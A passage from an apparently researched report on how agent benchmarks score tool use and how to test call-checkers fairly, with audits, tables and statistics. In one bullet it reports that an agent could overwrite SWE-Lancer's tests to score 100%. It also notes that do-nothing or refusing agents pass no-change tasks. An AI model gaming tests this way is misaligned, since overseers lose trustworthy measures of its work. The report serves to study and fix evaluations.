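The same test applies to the order of calls. Swapping two lookups usually changes nothing, but swapping a refund and a change of payment method could send the money to the wrong account. DisasterBench has no working tools to check against, so it requires that a rewrite have only one possible result, which is a reasonable substitute.

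Whichever normalisation rules researchers choose, they should apply them to the stored raw outputs of every method they compare, and publish the scores before and after. If the two scores differ greatly, as with V6, readers should check the rules before drawing conclusions about the model.

Free text needs different treatment. If a refund includes a note to the customer, the tool stores the note word for word, but many wordings would work equally well. The benchmark then needs a list of accepted answers or a judge, or it can replace the text with a placeholder, as *CallNavi* does for text without a single correct answer.

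## How tasks, success criteria and controls change the measured result

A task with several steps often has more than one correct sequence of calls, so most agent benchmarks score the outcome instead of each call. Scoring outcomes accepts more correct solutions, but the score then depends on which outcomes the benchmark's designers foresaw. On one set of airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45% to 79% after researchers corrected the tasks, with no change to the agent. Task errors that shift scores this much can hide or exaggerate the effect of a checker.

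### What three benchmarks count as success

BFCL's multi-turn tasks give an agent a series of requests and a set of simulated tools, such as a file system. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit that can run BFCL, the scorer checks the state of the simulated system at the end of each turn and whether the tools returned the results the request called for. A task counts as solved only if every turn passes.

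τ-bench waits until the conversation is over. Yao and colleagues define the score of a run as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches a reference database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes only if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also reports the two factors separately, which shows whether an agent changed the wrong thing or failed to tell the customer something.

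τ²-bench keeps both checks and adds others, such as assertions about the final state ("the phone has service"). Each task can use any subset of them. The Telecom tasks use only assertions.

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, comes with tests written for each task. After the run, the tests check the apps' databases for the changes the task required and for unexpected changes elsewhere. The agent has to pass every test.

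### What a correct outcome can hide

If the shop's agent sends `"25,00"`, gets an error and then sends 25.00, all three kinds of scoring would count this as a success, just as if the first call had been right. The score therefore doesn't show that the agent makes errors of form. On BFCL, however, the agent still fails if it corrects a mistake only in a later turn, because the earlier turn has already failed.

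An agent can also break a rule and still leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues point out that it may process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Enforcing confirmation therefore earns a checker no credit in the database comparison.

Other agents are marked as failing although they did nothing wrong. In one τ-bench task, Cuadron and colleagues found that the airline's policy allowed a new booking to include either no checked bags or three free ones, but only the booking without bags matched the reference answer.

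Harmless extra changes cause the same problem. If the shop's agent adds "mug arrived cracked" to the order record, the database no longer matches the reference, even though the refund is correct. Ignoring all extra changes would be worse, because the scorer would miss it if the agent also refunded someone else's order. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks in business software, compares the changes an agent made with a list of expected ones. The designer can set the scorer to ignore particular fields, such as the time of the last edit, and still penalise any other unexpected change.

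Inaction is the hardest case to score. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final database is the one the agent started with. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks require no change to the database. An agent that returns only empty messages passes all of these tasks, so it scored 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

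This flaw is especially misleading in tests of checkers. A checker that refused every write call would pass the same 38% of the airline tasks, and it could raise a weak agent's score while making the agent useless to customers. Reports of a gain on such tasks should therefore also give separate success rates for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't.

### How widespread the flaws are

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into a checklist with two main parts, task validity and outcome validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test, and *outcome validity* means that a passing score shows that the agent solved the task. Another part covers how researchers report results. For benchmarks that compare states, the checklist requires the reference to include every state that a correct solution can produce. The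 scorer should check both relevant and irrelevant parts of the environment, and the expected change should be too complex for an agent to produce by luck.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The errors went in both directions:

- In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the benchmark's own tests and score 100% without solving any task.
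- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little.
- In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that group by 28 points.

Tests written for each task can also be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found some wrong fixes passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

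### What happened when researchers corrected the tasks

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. In one airline task, the reference solution had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation that the customer didn't want. They estimate that wrong reference solutions limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. Necessary details were also missing from 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions. For example, a simulated customer might be told to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file and the benchmark accepted only one.

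They then tested SABER, the safeguard that adds reminders and user confirmation, on both versions of the airline tasks. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Agent | Original tasks, without → with SABER | Corrected tasks, without → with SABER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% (+17.3) | 78.9% → 82.0% (+3.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 56.0% (+4.7) | 72.1% → 80.3% (+8.2) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% (+14.0) | 58.5% → 78.2% (+19.7) |

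Without SABER, GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models on the original tasks and highest on the corrected ones. SABER's benefit for GPT-5 almost disappeared after the correction, while its benefit for the other two models grew. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that gains are consistently larger on corrected tasks, but this is true in only four of their six comparisons, counting retail. It is hard to predict whether correcting faulty tasks will raise or lower a measured gain, so the gain needs to be measured again on the corrected tasks.

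Princeton's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops the rest because of wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy, missing details or dates in the past. In March 2026, Sierra, which develops τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from the audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, and several came from Anthropic. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, says more than 75 tasks were corrected.

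Other benchmarks have also been revised. Zhu and colleagues helped fix CVE-Bench, which tests hacking skills. It had given credit for an attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the attack had failed. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents at the command line, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and agents then solved several that none had solved before.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the tasks was used. Correcting the tasks also doesn't stop an agent that does nothing from passing some of them, because leaving the database unchanged is still the right outcome when the agent should refuse a request.

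### An audit of 496 results

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often official benchmark scores disagree with human experts. They ran agents using Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on three other benchmarks. Three experts read the complete record of each run, including tool calls and changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The experts settled disagreements by discussion and spent 89 hours in total, or almost 11 minutes per task.

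| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database and messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Fixed rules and language-model judges both produced many errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the three experts initially agreed, so some of the 92 cases may be matters of opinion.

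A disagreement rate also overstates the error in the score, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. On τ²-bench, the scorer rejected eight runs that the experts accepted and accepted three that the experts rejected. The experts therefore counted five more successes, which raises the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. The audit doesn't give this breakdown for the other benchmarks.

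In BFCL, many problems came from comparing states. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 50 multi-turn tasks, and the official scorer had failed 25 of them. In 20 of these the state didn't match the reference, and in the other five the model gave an empty response. Some mismatches were real errors, such as a missing action. Others were differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, and in some cases the evaluation ended before the agent could make a correction. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 belong to each group.

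In one disputed case, a user wants to cancel two reservations and asks what their *other* upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, for $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The final database and all five expected actions match the reference, but the run fails because the reference requires the text "1628", a total that includes the flights the user is cancelling. The agent's arithmetic is easy to confirm, but the audit lists this case under τ²-bench Retail, although only the benchmark's airline tasks involve flights. That label raises doubts about how carefully the audit assigned cases to benchmarks.

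In another case, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the reference database was also unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a reward for doing nothing, but they don't explain why the reference included no return. If the shop's policy didn't allow one, the transfer may have been reasonable.

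### Why the same agent scored 58% and 77%

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% (55 of the 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

Each run repeated the whole process, so the variation has at least two sources. The agent may act differently each time, and so may the judge. By default, a language model first writes a new list of criteria for each task and then grades the agent against it, so the same behaviour can face stricter criteria in one run than in another. The experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from the judge. To measure that, researchers would have to save a record of the agent's actions in each run and grade each record repeatedly.

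The standard deviation is informative all the same. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success in each run, independently of the others, it would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

If the agent reliably solved some tasks and reliably failed others, its score would vary much less between runs. The measured variation of 5.4 points suggests that results on individual tasks were very unstable, or that something affected whole runs, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable. With this much variation, two single runs of the same agent could differ by 15 points by chance, which is more than many of the gains that developers report for checkers.

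### Scoring first attempts and repairs separately

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose an alternative benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Code first tests whether the required changes happened. For the refund, the code might test whether the shop's records contain one payment of 25 euros for order 4711. A language model judges only what code can't, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly, and it can't overrule a failed test.

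Tool-Veritas also gives the agent a limited chance to correct a call that returns an error, and records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair. If the refund tool rejects `"25,00"` and the agent then sends 25.00, the first attempt counts as failed and the repair as successful. A developer can see from the first-attempt score how many errors a check could prevent, while the score after repair is closer to what customers experience. Separating the scores doesn't help with silent failures, because they return no error to prompt a repair.

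The published results for Tool-Veritas give only one pass rate per model, so it is unknown how much repairs contributed. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), across 70 tasks and six models. This agreement rate is higher than for the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different. Tool-Veritas's own developers made the comparison, and they present it as support for the design, not as a controlled one.

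In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas rejected a run that the experts accepted. These errors were unevenly distributed:

| Model | Tasks passed, Tool-Veritas | Tasks passed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

According to Tool-Veritas, Sonnet beat MiniMax M3 by four tasks and Kimi beat GPT-4o mini by three, but the experts judged both pairs to be tied. Even a scorer that is right 95% of the time can therefore create differences between models if it rejects one model's style of solution more often than another's. The same could happen when comparing an agent with and without a checker, since the checker's feedback changes how the agent works.

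### Separating missing calls from wrong ones

A single success rate also doesn't show how many failures come from wrong arguments, which a check of pending actions can catch, and how many come from missing calls, which it usually can't. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. Its benchmark has 3,000 Chinese requests, of which 2,500 need one or more tool calls. The other 500 resemble requests for a tool but shouldn't trigger a call.

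| Model | All required calls right | Missed a call | Wrong argument | Called a tool wrongly (500 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

The three models got arguments wrong about equally often. GPT-5.4 had a much lower success rate because it missed more calls, so an argument checker would not fix most of its failures. For all three models, checking whether the user's request needs the tool could prevent many unnecessary calls.

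A language model assigned these categories by comparing each answer with a verified reference. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 300 cases and agreed with the model 94% to 97% of the time. They confirmed all of its labels for missed and unnecessary calls, but only 88% to 93% of its labels for wrong arguments. This is consistent with other studies, in which model judges also had difficulty with arguments.

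Xu and colleagues also changed the mix of easy, medium and hard requests from 40:40:20 to 60:30:10. The share of requests with every required call correct rose by 15 to 21 points, depending on the model. The two sets of requests may differ in other ways too. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.9% of the easy requests, 65.3% of the medium ones and 10.8% of the hard ones, and weighting these rates by the two mixes gives a gain of about 11 points, less than the reported 14.7. Even 11 points is more than many checkers add, so scores from different sets of tasks can't show which of two checkers is better.

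### How to test a checker

To find out whether a checker's verdicts help, a developer has to compare the agent with a version that differs only in those verdicts. In practice, this means the following:

1. **Use the same model, prompt and tools in both versions.** If the checker comes with new instructions for the agent, the control needs them too. In the DisasterBench study, a better prompt alone accounted for the apparent advantage of tree search.
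2. **Allow the same number of extra attempts.** If a flag gives the agent two more tries, the control should also get two more tries, and a limit on steps should affect both versions equally.
3. **Add a control that flags at random.** It should flag as many calls as the real checker and ask the agent to reconsider without giving a specific reason. With one of the agents in the JevAct experiments, random flags worked as well as the real gate.
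4. **Keep the execution path fixed.** IEC-Bench showed that the software between the agent and its tools can change success rates more than most checkers do.
5. **Report false alarms and their consequences.** The test has to include actions that were right to begin with, and the report should say how many of them the checker flagged and how many ended up wrong.
6. **Report the cost.** This includes tokens, money and delay, as well as any questions to the user.
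7. **Run every version several times**, and publish the result of each task in each run.

Comparing the results with those of an agent that does nothing, or of a checker that blocks every write call, shows how much of the score requires no skill. The final test should use tasks that the developers did not consult while designing the checker, since the checker may be tailored to any they did consult.

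Errors by simulated users also affect the measured result. For τ²-bench, annotators read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The simulated user made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail conversations and 16% of the telecom conversations. Errors made the task impossible for the agent to solve in 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations, respectively. A checker can't prevent these failures, and one that asks the user more questions may cause more of them, because the simulated user can make an error in each answer. Repeating the test with a different simulator is a useful precaution, since JevAct's gain on Telecom disappeared when another model played the user.

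### pass@k and pass^k

With several runs per task, researchers can report either the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds (pass@k) or the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k). If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, Yao and colleagues estimate the two values for that task as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and it is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. One formula gives the share of these choices that contain at least one success, and the other gives the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

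Suppose the shop's agent handles a refund correctly in two of three runs. Of the three possible pairs of runs, one has two successes, and all three have at least one success.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| pass^k | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The same three runs can score 100% under pass@k and zero under pass^k. For refunds, pass^k is more relevant, because the shop can't run a payment three times and keep the best result. pass@k is appropriate when attempts do no harm and someone can recognise the right one, for example when an agent proposes several versions of a program and reliable tests pick the one that works.

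pass^k also shows whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all of eight. If every task had had the same 61% chance, only 2% would have succeeded eight times in a row. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and others badly. In that situation, a developer can learn more from examining the unreliable tasks than from the average.

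### What 50 tasks can establish

JevAct, PolicyGuard and SPARC all report results on the same 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which uses the original versions of these tasks, gives a typical score. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 56% of them, or 28, in a single run. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of this kind is

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.14

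or 42% to 70%. (The "confidence intervals" on the leaderboard itself are only the lowest and highest scores across an agent's runs, and an agent with one run has none.)

Testing an agent with and without a checker on the same tasks can give a more precise comparison than using different tasks for each version, because only the tasks whose results differ matter. Suppose a checker raises the score from 28 to 31 out of 50 tasks by rescuing five and breaking two. If the checker made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still occur 45% of the time. The approximate confidence interval for the improvement runs from −4 to +16 percentage points. Even a checker that broke nothing would have to rescue six tasks, a gain of 12 points, for the improvement to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

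More runs reduce part of this uncertainty and can be cheap. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and user, one τ²-bench task cost about 15 cents, so running 50 tasks four times with a checker and four times without would cost about $58, plus the cost of the checker itself. Repeating the same 50 tasks gives a better estimate of how the agent does on them but little evidence of whether they are representative, so three runs of 50 tasks are not equivalent to one run of 150.

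A checker's benefit is harder to measure when the agent is stronger. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that τ²-bench and similar benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning that strong agents already solve most of the tasks. If an agent fails only five of 50 tasks, a checker can fix at most five, and some of those may have wrong answer keys.

Running more tasks makes it easier to detect whether a checker helps. If a checker turns 10% of tasks from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures, a test needs about 470 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. τ²-bench includes a program that combines 15 groups of small faults, such as a phone in airplane mode, into 2,285 Telecom tasks, of which the benchmark normally uses 114. But these tasks reuse the same faults, so 470 of them would provide less evidence than 470 unrelated tasks.
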